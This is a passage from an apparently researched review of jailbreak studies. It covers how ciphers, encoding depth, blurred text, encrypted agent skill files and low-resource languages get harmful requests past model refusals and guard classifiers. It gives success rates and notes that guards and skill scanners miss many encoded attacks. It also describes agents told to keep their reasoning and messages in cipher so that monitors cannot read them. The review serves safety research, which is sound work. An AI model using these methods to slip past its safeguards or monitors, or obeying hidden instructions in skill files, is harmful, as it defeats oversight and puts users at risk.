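By 2026 the models in both studies were well behind the best ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested five of the company's models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran Opus 4.6 both normally and with its thinking set to maximum, which lets it write out much longer reasoning before it answers.

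The study used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from people who had been trying to break real safeguards, either for rewards from Anthropic or as professional testers. Nineteen used ciphers. The other nine used methods such as role-play, false instructions or machine-optimised strings. The test questions were harmless and came from five multiple-choice science tests, mainly in biology.

The researchers also gave the attacker a fair chance to get the best out of each jailbreak. They asked every question in ten ways, such as requesting the answer alone, requesting step-by-step reasoning, or telling the model to decode the text fully before thinking about it. For each combination of model, test and jailbreak, they kept the result of whichever way worked best. They did the same for the plain questions, and defined the loss as

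loss = 1 − (best accuracy with the jailbreak / best accuracy without it)

Averaged over all the tests and jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Based on the published accuracies, the losses were about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5, 12% for Opus 4.5 and 11% for Opus 4.6 without maximum thinking. The table shows the two ends of the range.

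| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, plain → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP (biology knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT (practical virology, text only) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
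| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA work) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from one test, CloningScenarios. Without it, the model's average loss would be about 3.5%. The test seems to be very small, since every plain score on it fits a set of 33 questions. On a set that size, Opus 4.6's plain score of 97.0% means 32 right answers. If it had got 30 right, its loss on the test would have been about 19% instead of 24.5%.

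Ciphers explain much of the trend. Zhu and colleagues examined the GPQA Diamond transcripts of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and task success. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The stronger models had almost no trouble with Base64, Morse code or letters swapped for similar-looking digits, but a few more elaborate ciphers still hurt every model's performance. So much of what this study calls a tax is a failure to recover the request, which is a separate factor from answer quality in the three-factor formula.

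The losses from jailbreaks without ciphers also fell, but in a different pattern, dropping sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then mostly staying below 10%.

An attacker can choose the jailbreaks that reduce answer quality least, so the average over all 28 doesn't quite reflect the loss they would face. For each model, most of the jailbreaks reduce quality only a little and a few reduce it a lot, with fewer of these harmful ones for stronger models. Most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's live classifiers, but one that does, an automated search for misleading opening text, reduced Opus 4.6's answer quality by only 2% at maximum thinking.

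Even an average loss is small compared with the possible gain in evasion. If a disguise doubled the chance of getting past the safeguards but made the model lose 7.7% of its accuracy, the chance of a useful answer would still rise by about 85%. The attacker may also care less about the percentage lost than about how the answers compare with what other models could give. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did when answering plain questions.

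Multiple-choice scores understate the loss, because a model that can't decode a question can still guess. WMDP has four options, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. Haiku 4.5 scored 57 points above chance on that test without a jailbreak and 30 points above it with one, a loss of 47%, compared with 33% when calculated from raw scores. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%, so it makes the difference between the models larger.

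Some of the ten ways of asking also gave the model more help than a real attacker could. In the five that used two messages, the model worked on the disguised question first and then got the answer options in plain text. Someone with a forbidden request has no list of options to send, and a classifier could read any list sent in plain text.

These questions also differ from real misuse because they are harmless. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak lowers answer quality as much on harmful questions as on harmless ones. But a model might give vague steps or leave out details when a question is harmful, and a test made of harmless questions would not detect this.

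### Reasoning, length and longer tasks

The loss from jailbreaks varied by test, averaging 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP across all the models. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how much reasoning a test requires. They estimated this by comparing each model's accuracy on the plain questions when it answered at once with its accuracy under the best way of asking. By this estimate, reasoning added about 1 percentage point on WMDP, 7 on ProtocolQA and VCT, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond.

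For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ranking the tests by this measure gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss (a rank correlation of 0.90). For Haiku 4.5 the correlation was only 0.30. This makes sense if Haiku 4.5 usually failed to decode the questions, because a model that can't read a question does equally badly whether it calls for reasoning or memory. A stronger model can decode the question, but handling the disguise may interfere with its reasoning. There were only five tests, which also differed in subject and length, so this pattern is only plausible, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

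Nikolić and colleagues found that harder maths problems did not carry a higher tax, but this doesn't really contradict a difference between reasoning and recall. Their easy and hard problems all need several steps of reasoning, so comparing them barely tests that difference.

Length was a better predictor. Language models read text in small pieces called tokens, and a cipher can turn one word into dozens of them. Across the 28 jailbreaks, the number of tokens each jailbreak added had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss it caused. The link held among the ciphers (0.59) and among the other jailbreaks (0.72), so it isn't only due to ciphers being long. Length may also help explain the results on CloningScenarios, where the questions are already long and the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens, compared with 1,300 to 2,300 on the other tests.

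The loss in answer quality had no significant correlation with how improbable the disguised prompt was under Sonnet 4.5. Some of the longest disguises repeat the same few symbols, which makes each symbol easy to predict but the whole text tedious to decode. A filter that rejects improbable text would therefore not reliably separate the disguises that reduce answer quality least from those that reduce it most.

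These results all come from questions that the model answers in one or two turns. Someone planning real harm might want an AI agent to do longer tasks, so Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on 30 open-ended biology tasks. In each task, an agent searched the web, handed parts of the work to other agents and wrote up an answer. They used a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, which scored 58.6% without a jailbreak.

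At first the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, which any monitor could have read. The researchers then told it to keep its thinking, its messages to other agents and its final answer in cipher. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, answer quality fell by an average of 40%. The losses ranged from 1.7% for the letter shift ROT13 to 75.6% for a method that hides the request in a long series of examples.

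Disguise may reduce answer quality more on long tasks. That would fit earlier work by Guo, Sleight and Roger, cited by Zhu and colleagues, in which models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason in it. But the 40% loss is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker would lose, because the agents didn't stay in cipher. They reverted to plain text in between about a quarter and three quarters of their turns, depending on the method. Forcing them to stay in cipher might raise the loss, while a jailbreak designed for agents might lower it. The only jailbreak tested in AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark that Nikolić and colleagues discuss, did little damage to agents' work.

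### Why the 2025 and 2026 results differ

Nikolić and colleagues ran their attacks on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most attacks, the tax was about equally high at all three sizes. They concluded that more capable models do not reduce it. A year later, Zhu and colleagues, whose study differed in nearly every respect that could affect the result, found that the tax fell by three quarters between their weakest and strongest models.

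| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Plain accuracy on WMDP biology | 69.5% to 82.8% | 82.2% to 89.9% |
| Disguises | Translation and rewording by another model; no ciphers | 19 ciphers; no rewording by another model |
| Ways of asking | One required answer format | Best of ten |
| Unanswered questions | Left out | Counted as wrong |

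The type of disguise probably matters most. A stronger model can decode more ciphers, but it can't recover information that a rewording left out. Nikolić and colleagues used the small GPT-4o-mini for PAIR's rewording with targets of every size, so if it dropped a number from a maths problem, neither the 8B nor the 405B model received that number. If so, the loss of answer quality from ciphers should shrink as models improve, but the loss from careless rewording should not, and the two studies found this pattern.

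That can't be the whole explanation. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewording model in TAP to leave the core of each question alone, yet TAP still caused one of the two largest drops in accuracy on grade-school maths. Either the rewording model ignored the instruction, or the material it added around the question distracted the target model and caused mistakes. A stronger target should be less affected by distraction, much as Sonnet 4 handled role-play and false instructions better than Haiku 4.5 did.

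The two studies probably also differ because they tested models in different ranges of ability. On WMDP, the largest Llama model and Haiku 4.5 had almost the same plain accuracy, 82.8% and 82.2%. The prompts weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the weakest model in the 2026 study was about as able as the strongest in the 2025 study. On grade-school maths, plain accuracy rose by only 1.2 points from the 70B model to the 405B model. A loss that shrinks with ability could easily look flat over so small a difference. This explanation is weaker for the step from 8B to 70B, where plain accuracy rose by nearly 12 points.

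Choosing the best of ten prompts favoured the stronger models. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode first, while Haiku 4.5 most often did best when asked for the answer alone. With a single fixed prompt, the accuracy loss would probably have fallen less steeply as models got stronger. But Zhu and colleagues put the usual effect of a fixed prompt at several percentage points of accuracy. The average drop was 20.4 points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to have produced the whole trend.

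The scoring rules have the same effect. A weak model's muddled reply with no final answer loses marks under the 2026 rule but is left out of the calculation under the 2025 rule. The 2025 maths problems also had no answer options to guess from, which made a 91% loss possible. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 79% right on WMDP, a four-option test, so pure guessing there would produce a loss of only about 68%.

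Neither study tested the same ciphers and rewording methods on one family of models from weak to strong, which would separate these explanations. Until someone does, the 2026 result is the better guide to ciphers on current models. Given that result, defenders have little reason to expect a cipher the model can read to worsen its answer to a short question. The result provides almost no evidence about requests that another model has reworded.

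## Experiments that vary the depth of an encoding

The 19 ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tested differ in many ways, so it's hard to tell how much any single change hinders an attacker. A code with one adjustable setting makes the trade-off easier to see. Researchers can raise its *encoding depth*, the amount of work needed to turn the text back into plain language, and record how often the model refuses, answers or produces nonsense at each depth.

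In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) varied how many of the 26 letters a code replaces, which they call the code's *dispersion*. At 0 the text is ordinary English, and at 26 every letter becomes another letter or a number. If a swaps places with o, and e with i, the dispersion is 4 and the question about the rye loaf becomes "Haw lang shauld E boki o ryi laof en o hat avin?"

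Dispersion is only a rough measure of difficulty. That code changes 15 of the sentence's 36 letters, but swapping j with q and x with z also has a dispersion of 4 and would change none of them. A shift of one place along the alphabet has the maximum dispersion of 26 but is easy to undo, because one rule covers every letter. Huang and colleagues generated their codes at random, so there was no such rule, and they tried several codes at each setting, which reduces the effect of chance.

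### Where success peaks

Huang and colleagues tested the widest range of settings on two inexpensive models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, using 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. They tried each request six times with different random codes and counted a success if any attempt produced a harmful answer. A language model judged the answers, and people then checked those it had marked as harmful and removed the mistakes.

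When few letters were changed, the models could read the requests and often refused them. Refusals fell to zero as more letters were changed. The attack success rate rose to a peak at intermediate dispersion and then also fell to zero, because the models increasingly repeated meaningless words or gave short replies with no useful content. The three-factor formula gives the same rise and fall when disguise affects both the safeguards and the model.

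The researchers also encoded questions from MMLU, the general exam, and gave them to four models. Accuracy fell steadily, with no peak, as they replaced more letters or used longer numbers for each letter. The exam questions are harmless, so the models have no reason to refuse them, and encoding brings no benefit to offset the lost accuracy.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain because, with 35 requests, a success rate near 50% could be off by about 16 percentage points in either direction. The six attempts also make the success rates much higher than they would be with one. Neither problem casts much doubt on the curve's overall shape, since success fell to zero at the deepest encodings.

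An MMLU score doesn't show whether a model misread the question or read it correctly and then answered badly. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) directly measured how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered requests encoded with stacks of one to six ciphers. The recovery rate fell with each longer stack, while attack success rose, peaked and then fell. In *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026) likewise found that added complexity brought diminishing returns because models recovered fewer requests. They also found that Phi-4's apparent safety was probably due to misreading.

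The same pattern appears with blurred pictures of text, which involve no code. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, put 770 harmful requests, all wrapped in a role-play, into images at nine resolutions. The models gave almost no harmful answers at the lowest resolutions, where they could read almost nothing, and few at the highest, where they read nearly everything. In between, Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcribed 92% of the characters correctly and gave harmful answers to 42.9% of the requests, though it had answered none of them as ordinary text. Much of the attack's success depended on the role-play. Without it, the two models that the researchers checked answered only 9% and 12% of the requests at the same resolutions.

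*StructBreak* (2026) found that success against GPT-5 rose and then levelled off, without falling, as images contained more nodes, up to an average of 40. Success was about 43% with the fewest nodes, 58% with intermediate numbers and about 95% with the most. Perhaps GPT-5 could still read even the most complicated images. If so, success might still fall with images too complicated for it to read.

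### The same code on stronger and weaker models

An encoding that is too deep for one model to understand may be easy for another. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* by adding a second simple cipher to a simple word-substitution code. They tested 50 harmful requests on four models.

| Model | Recovery rate, one layer → two | Attack success rate, one layer → two |
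|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% → 92% | 40% → 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% → 2% | 66% → 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% → 8% | 54% → 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 0% | 88% → 46% |

The second layer nearly doubled the attack's success against the only model that could still read the text, but reduced it against the other three. Llama 3.1 8B fully recovered none of the two-layer requests, yet gave harmful answers to 46% of them. Handa and colleagues think the models pieced together the meaning from fragments. The prompts also included an uncoded sentence urging the model to help, which may have revealed the topic, and nobody checked the automated judge's verdicts the way Huang and colleagues did.

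Huang and colleagues argue that attacks of this kind get stronger as models improve. For several model families, they plotted attack success against MMLU accuracy over a range of codes. The more capable model in a family had a higher peak attack success and higher MMLU accuracy at that peak. An attacker would therefore get harmful answers more often from the more capable model, and the answers would be better.

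The claim about accuracy is more convincing than the claim about success. It fits the later finding that the jailbreak tax from ciphers falls as models improve. It also makes sense, because a stronger model can read a code deep enough to avoid refusal while losing less of its ability. The claim about success rests on only 35 requests, and Huang and colleagues' main test, which used 320, had less clear-cut results.

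| Model | Letters changed | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 20 | 82.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 20 | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 | 20 | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 36 | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 40 | 59.1% |

The attack did slightly worse against Opus than against Haiku, and slightly worse against GPT-4o than against GPT-4o mini, even though Opus and GPT-4o were the more capable models. To save money, the researchers searched most thoroughly for good settings on the cheaper models, so they may have missed better ones for Opus and GPT-4o. A stronger model can also have better refusal training, which a measure of its reading ability would not capture.

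Gemini models were an exception to the pattern. Attacks on them kept improving as the codes got easier, with no turning point. That would happen if the models seldom refused even nearly plain-text requests, because a deeper code would then only make the answers worse. Song and colleagues' results for a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fit this explanation. It gave harmful answers to 47.5% of their requests as ordinary text, and the best choice of blur raised this only to 57.5%.

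Huang and colleagues tested only models from 2024, so their numbers are of little use for predicting what a current model would do. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of them, lost all its ability on the exam when every letter became a four- or five-digit number. Newer models can probably read deeper codes, so the falling side of the curve would begin at a greater depth. The rising side also depends on how developers have changed refusal training since then.

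### Three guards for one model

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a guard has to be as capable as the model it protects. They attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one guard on its inputs and another on its outputs, both of which could see the whole conversation. For the guards, they used GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, with instructions to look for harmful content. They made six attempts at each harmful request and one at each of 100 harmless requests, which they encoded in the same way.

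| Guard | Attack success rate | Harmless requests that set off the guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | n/a |
| GPT-4o mini | about 65% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | near 0% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 64% | 0% |

Haiku's blocking was near-perfect because it rejected almost every encoded message. That policy might be acceptable for many products, because few honest customers write in a homemade cipher. How much it would inconvenience customers depends on how the guard treats plain questions and ordinary technical text, such as computer data, and the experiment didn't test those.

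The GPT-4o mini and Sonnet guards had equally small effects on the attack success rate. An attacker with six attempts needs only one to get through, so even a guard that stops a fair number of attempts lowers this rate only slightly. If the attempts were independent, a 73.8% success rate over six would mean about 20% for each one. Either guard would then have reduced that to about 16%, stopping roughly a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have worked. GPT-4o mini also blocked 12% of the harmless requests, so it was only a little better than a guard that blocks at random. Sonnet blocked no harmless requests, so although it missed most of the attacks, it could evidently tell some harmful requests from harmless ones.

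Huang and colleagues expected a guard made from the target model itself to limit the attack properly. When the target was Sonnet, the guard needed three calls to Sonnet for every answer, and the attack remained mostly effective. This result fits poorly with the idea that a guard as capable as the target model can protect it.

One possible explanation consistent with the argument for parity is that two copies of a model have the same knowledge but do different amounts of work. The target writes a long encoded answer and may decode the request along the way, while a guard that must give a verdict immediately may never decode it. The two copies would then have equal ability but unequal processing time, and the formal argument requires both to be equal.

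Alternatively, the guard may have decoded the requests but misjudged them. A second copy of Sonnet has had the same refusal training as the first, so it may fail to recognise harm in the same unfamiliar text. The experiment can't show whether the guard decoded the requests, because the researchers didn't measure how many it recovered. It allowed every harmless request, but a guard that allows whatever it can't read would do the same. If it did decode them, parity is not enough, and a guard also needs training to apply its judgement to what it has decoded.

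### Unfamiliar text or an overloaded model

On the rising side of the curve, refusals disappear while the model can still read the request. Wei and colleagues would explain this as mismatched generalization, meaning that refusal training didn't cover such text. Huang and colleagues prefer an explanation they call *computational overload*. A model that answers in code has to translate the request, judge whether it is harmful, work out an answer and translate that answer back. If translation uses most of the available computation, less is left for the other steps, including judging harm.

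A curve of success against encoding depth can't show which explanation is right, because refusals should fall with depth under both. Each additional changed letter makes the text harder to decode and less like anything in refusal training.

Codes that are about equally easy to read give a better test. In experiments by Handa and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly decoded all the requests in Base64 and 98% of those in the word-replacement code, which the researchers had devised. It gave harmful answers to 10% of the Base64 requests and 40% of those in the new code. Familiarity explains this difference more readily than overload does, because GPT-4o had almost no trouble reading either code, and Base64 had been a well-known jailbreak since 2023, so OpenAI had had time to train against it.

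Huang and colleagues' own results also fit this. They tried 11 encodings from earlier studies on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at least one of them worked for 20.9% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 86.3% for their random codes. The random codes had 20 attempts instead of 11, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

Familiarity also affects how well the target model decodes a request. When Handa and colleagues gave two models harmless sentences to decode, the models got 45% right in common encodings, 25% in less common ones and 16% in encodings invented for the test. Accuracy was also about 23 points lower for strings of random characters than for real sentences, so the models were partly guessing from context. An attacker who invents a code to avoid refusal training therefore makes the request harder for the model to decode, at least with models of that age.

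Song and colleagues provide the best evidence for overload. The models usually refused a request when the image was sharp, so their refusal training did extend to pictures of text. That training failed when the same request was harder to read, though the models could still transcribe most of the text. The researchers also trained simple detectors to recognise harmful text from a model's internal activity. The detectors found signs of harm in the early layers when the images were sharp, but only in later layers when they were blurred, perhaps too late to trigger a refusal.

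A literal shortage of computation seems unlikely, however. Blurred images take up fewer tokens than sharp ones, so the researchers added blank space until both had the same number. The success rate against Alibaba's Qwen3-VL stayed at 69% for blurred images, compared with 35% for sharp ones. Song and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of reading the text explains the result. That may be so, but blurred text could also be less familiar to the model from refusal training than sharp text. They try to rule this out with a two-dimensional plot in which the two kinds of image overlap, but compressing thousands of dimensions into two can easily hide a difference.

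If deciphering a request interferes with judging whether it is harmful, doing one after the other should help. Song and colleagues told Qwen3-VL to transcribe the text, then assess whether it was harmful, and then respond. Attack success fell from 67.4% to 4%. But the instruction also included a reminder to refuse harmful requests, and they didn't test that reminder without the transcription, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the steps.

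Sun and colleagues made a similar change without a safety reminder. They had models write out the decoded request before answering it, which their main experiment had told the models not to do. The attack's success rate fell from 86% to 51% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 94% to 79% against Llama 3.3 70B, but rose from 95% to 98% against GPT-4o. Writing out the request in plain language first therefore didn't reliably restore refusals, though these prompts also surrounded the request with a persuasive scenario that a model might have accepted even with no disguise.

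Sonnet's poor performance as a guard also counts against overload. The guard had to read and judge the text, but it didn't have to compose an answer or translate one into code. If overload were the problem, the guard should have judged better than the target, but it stopped only perhaps a fifth of the successful attempts. However, the experiment can't rule out that reading the code was most of the burden.

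Extra reasoning doesn't clearly help either. In *Three Minds, One Legend*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave harmful answers more often with its reasoning mode on than off for every stack of two or more ciphers. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal signal behind refusals weakens as a model's reasoning gets longer. That resembles overload, but the cause would be a long stretch of other material drawing attention away from the request, and more computation would make it worse.

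For ciphers, the evidence better supports unfamiliarity, because it explains why equally readable codes have such different success rates. Overload, or something like it, may add to the problem when text is hard to read. If unfamiliarity is the cause, developers can train models to refuse requests in more kinds of code, though an attacker can always invent another. If overload is the cause, such training would help less, and it would be better to decode the text before judging it.

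### Translating a cipher and thinking in it

A cipher can make it harder for the model to reason, whatever its effect on refusals. Guo, Sleight and Roger found in *All Code, No Thought* (2025) that models translate ciphers better than they reason in them. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss in performance comes from the reasoning and not from failing to understand the cipher.

Zhu and colleagues' own results are consistent with this for the stronger models, whose scores fell more on tests that need more reasoning. The number of tokens that a jailbreak added also predicted the drop best on GPQA Diamond, the test that depended most on reasoning (rank correlation 0.85). They suggest that handling the disguise causes small errors that build up over a chain of steps, but they didn't test this.

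A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 36%. A disguise that slightly lowers accuracy per step could therefore ruin a long calculation but barely affect a short factual answer, which takes few steps.

How much of the model's ability an attacker loses therefore depends on which parts of the exchange must be in cipher. If the developer uses only an input classifier, the model can decode the request once, then reason and answer in plain language. If a classifier also checks the answer, the model must encode that too. If the developer also monitors the model's reasoning, the model must reason in cipher throughout, which Guo, Sleight and Roger found models struggle to do.

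### Decoding with tools

All these difficulties arise when the model does the decoding itself. Many models can now run programs as agents, and a program can undo a layer of encryption without error in a fraction of a second. *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (Chen, Chen and Yu, 2026) tested agents with such tools, including some built on models as recent as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

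Chen and colleagues' attack differs from an ordinary jailbreak because the user is the victim. Users can extend an agent by installing *skills*, which are files of instructions, often written by strangers. The researchers hid harmful instructions in skill files and checked whether the agent recovered and obeyed them while doing an honest task. The simple version encoded the hidden instructions with a letter shift. The layered version encrypted them with AES, a modern encryption standard, and used a letter shift to hide the password and directions for decrypting them. No model could realistically decrypt AES just by reading it, but the agents had a program that could. Each condition had 139 cases.

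| Model | Recovery rate, simple → layered | Attack success rate, simple → layered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9% → 94.2% | 11.5% → 29.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1% → 61.9% | 5.0% → 6.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2% → 71.2% | 31.7% → 40.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 84.2% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 78.4% → 38.8% | 5.8% → 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4% → 36.0% | 20.1% → 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46.8% → 26.6% | 20.9% → 7.2% |
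| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4% → 0% | 1.4% → 0% |

Four of the eight models recovered the layered message more often than the simple one, and the other four recovered it less often. Among the four that improved, the extra layer did not lower the share of decoding attempts that succeeded. GPT-6 Sol recovered the simple message in 36 of 46 attempts and the layered message in 131 of 136, so its improvement came mostly from trying more often. For the other three, the share of attempts that succeeded rose by 1 to 7 percentage points.

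The four that did worse may have done so for reasons other than the difficulty of the encryption. In some runs, Qwen3.8 decoded the outer layer, recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it and stopped. With the simple message, the same behaviour would have counted as a recovery followed by a refusal to act. Each layer that an agent has to decode step by step gives it another chance to notice that something is wrong, and better tools don't remove this drawback of depth.

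Agents also have to notice the message and decide that it's worth decoding. Chen and colleagues shortened the skill files for their main test. When they put the layered message into the original, longer files, using the same encryption and tool, recovery fell from 71.2% to 3.6% for Gemma 4 31B and from 93.5% to 28.8% for Muse Glimmer. The longer files may have distracted the agents, though the shortening had also changed the files' wording and organisation.

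The model may also refuse after it recovers the plain text. Under the simple cipher, Gemma 4 31B carried out the attack in 59.5% of the cases where it had recovered the instruction, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 2.6%. These instructions came from a stranger's file, which an agent already has reason to distrust, so the figures don't measure how often the same models would refuse a harmful request that their own user had encrypted.

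So if an attacker's agent is willing to use the tool, extra depth barely hinders it from recovering the message. The extra depth may not do much to evade detection either. Cisco's skill scanner flagged 6 of the 139 files with a letter shift and 4 of the 139 with the extra encryption, so even the simplest disguise already evaded it almost completely. The extra layer could matter more against a better guard. But the agent needs the password to decrypt the message, and in this experiment the password was in the same file, behind a letter shift, so a guard with the same file and the same program could decrypt the message too.

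## Comparisons between languages

In experiments with ciphers, it is hard to separate the effect of a text being difficult to read from the effect of similar text being rare in refusal training. Comparing languages separates these effects better, because a translated request keeps roughly the same meaning and some languages have plenty of general training text but hardly any safety examples. These languages provide a natural experiment in which a harmful request has four possible outcomes.

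| | Refusal training works in the language | Refusal training doesn't work in the language |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the language well | Refusal | Useful harmful answer |
| The model reads the language poorly | Refusal if it recognises the harm, otherwise a muddle | Muddled or off-topic reply |

A language is dangerous when the model understands it well but safety training covers it poorly. A language that one model reads poorly can become dangerous, as Base64 did between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, if the next model learns it and the developer adds no safety training for it.

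Comparisons between languages are imperfect experiments because companies rarely publish how much safety data they have in each language. Researchers usually rank languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. That share reflects only general text, and it is a crude guide even to how well models understand a language. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up about 0.0095% of the collection, but models probably handle Afrikaans better because it is so close to Dutch.

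### GPT-4 and its contemporaries in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages. They sent the requests to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand.

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
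| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |

GPT-4 refused requests in Hmong least often, but it gave nearly twice as many harmful answers in Zulu as in Hmong. Excluding unclear replies, it answered 86% of the Hmong requests and 76% of the Zulu ones. Refusal training had almost no effect in Hmong, and GPT-4's poor grasp of the language mostly limited the attack. Some of the unclear replies only named the language or translated the request into English. In others, GPT-4 misread a word, such as taking a computer "script" for the script of a play.

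The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. It is a fair measure of the threat from an attacker, who could try all four, but a poor baseline for later tests of single languages.

In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1% of the English prompts and 10% of those in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three languages with the least web text.

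That seems far below the 53% for Zulu, but most of the difference may come from the choice of languages. Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4 and found similar rates of harmful answers in Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%) and Arabic (3.7% and 3.5%). These close matches are partly luck, since the prompts differed and the rates in Thai were further apart (10.4% and 5.1%). Still, they suggest that GPT-4 was unusually vulnerable in Zulu and Scots Gaelic, which it understood fairly well but in which it often failed to refuse harmful requests.

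Deng and colleagues also ran their prompts on open models, whose results fit the other combinations.

| Model | English: unsafe, invalid | Bengali, Swahili and Javanese: unsafe, invalid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1%, 0% | 10%, 6% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 1%, 0% | 2%, 33% |
| Vicuna (no safety training) | 57%, 5% | 29%, 62% |

Llama 2 Chat hardly ever gave an unsafe answer in the three languages, but a third of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant, so its low rate of unsafe answers is weak evidence of safety. Vicuna, which had no safety training to get around, gave half as many unsafe answers in the three languages as in English, and most of its replies in those languages were invalid.

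The researchers then changed the safety coverage directly by fine-tuning ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) on 500 question-and-answer pairs, 50 in each of the ten languages. About a third of the pairs were unsafe requests with suitable refusals. A few hundred examples were enough to cut the model's unsafe rate in the nine non-English languages by more than half, from 10.2% to 4.0%, at least in languages included in the training.

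### What an unfamiliar language costs the attacker

An unfamiliar language can also work against the attacker when a model does have safety training but something else has already overcome its refusals.

Deng and colleagues saw this trade-off when they combined translated requests with a well-known role-play prompt. With the role-play in English, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 80.9% of the time. When they translated the role-play too, the rate fell to 58.7%, with the largest drops in the languages with the least web text. They suspected that ChatGPT no longer fully understood the instructions.

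In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) took 55 long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden subject and replayed them on seven commercial models. The average jailbreak success rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in Zulu and 46% in Xhosa. The models also produced more gibberish and unrelated replies in Zulu and Xhosa.

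Success rates rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in Zulu and Xhosa when native speakers corrected the opening message and carried on the conversation themselves. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates without native speakers to poor machine translation, but rates also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The speakers could adapt to the model's replies, and they tested only three of the seven models, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from better translation.

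Answers may get worse as well as less frequent. Murphy and colleagues found that cipher and low-resource-language conditions lowered answer quality in their fine-tuned models by more than would be expected from the refusal rates, though their main language condition used English requests with answers in the other language.

### How far the gap has closed

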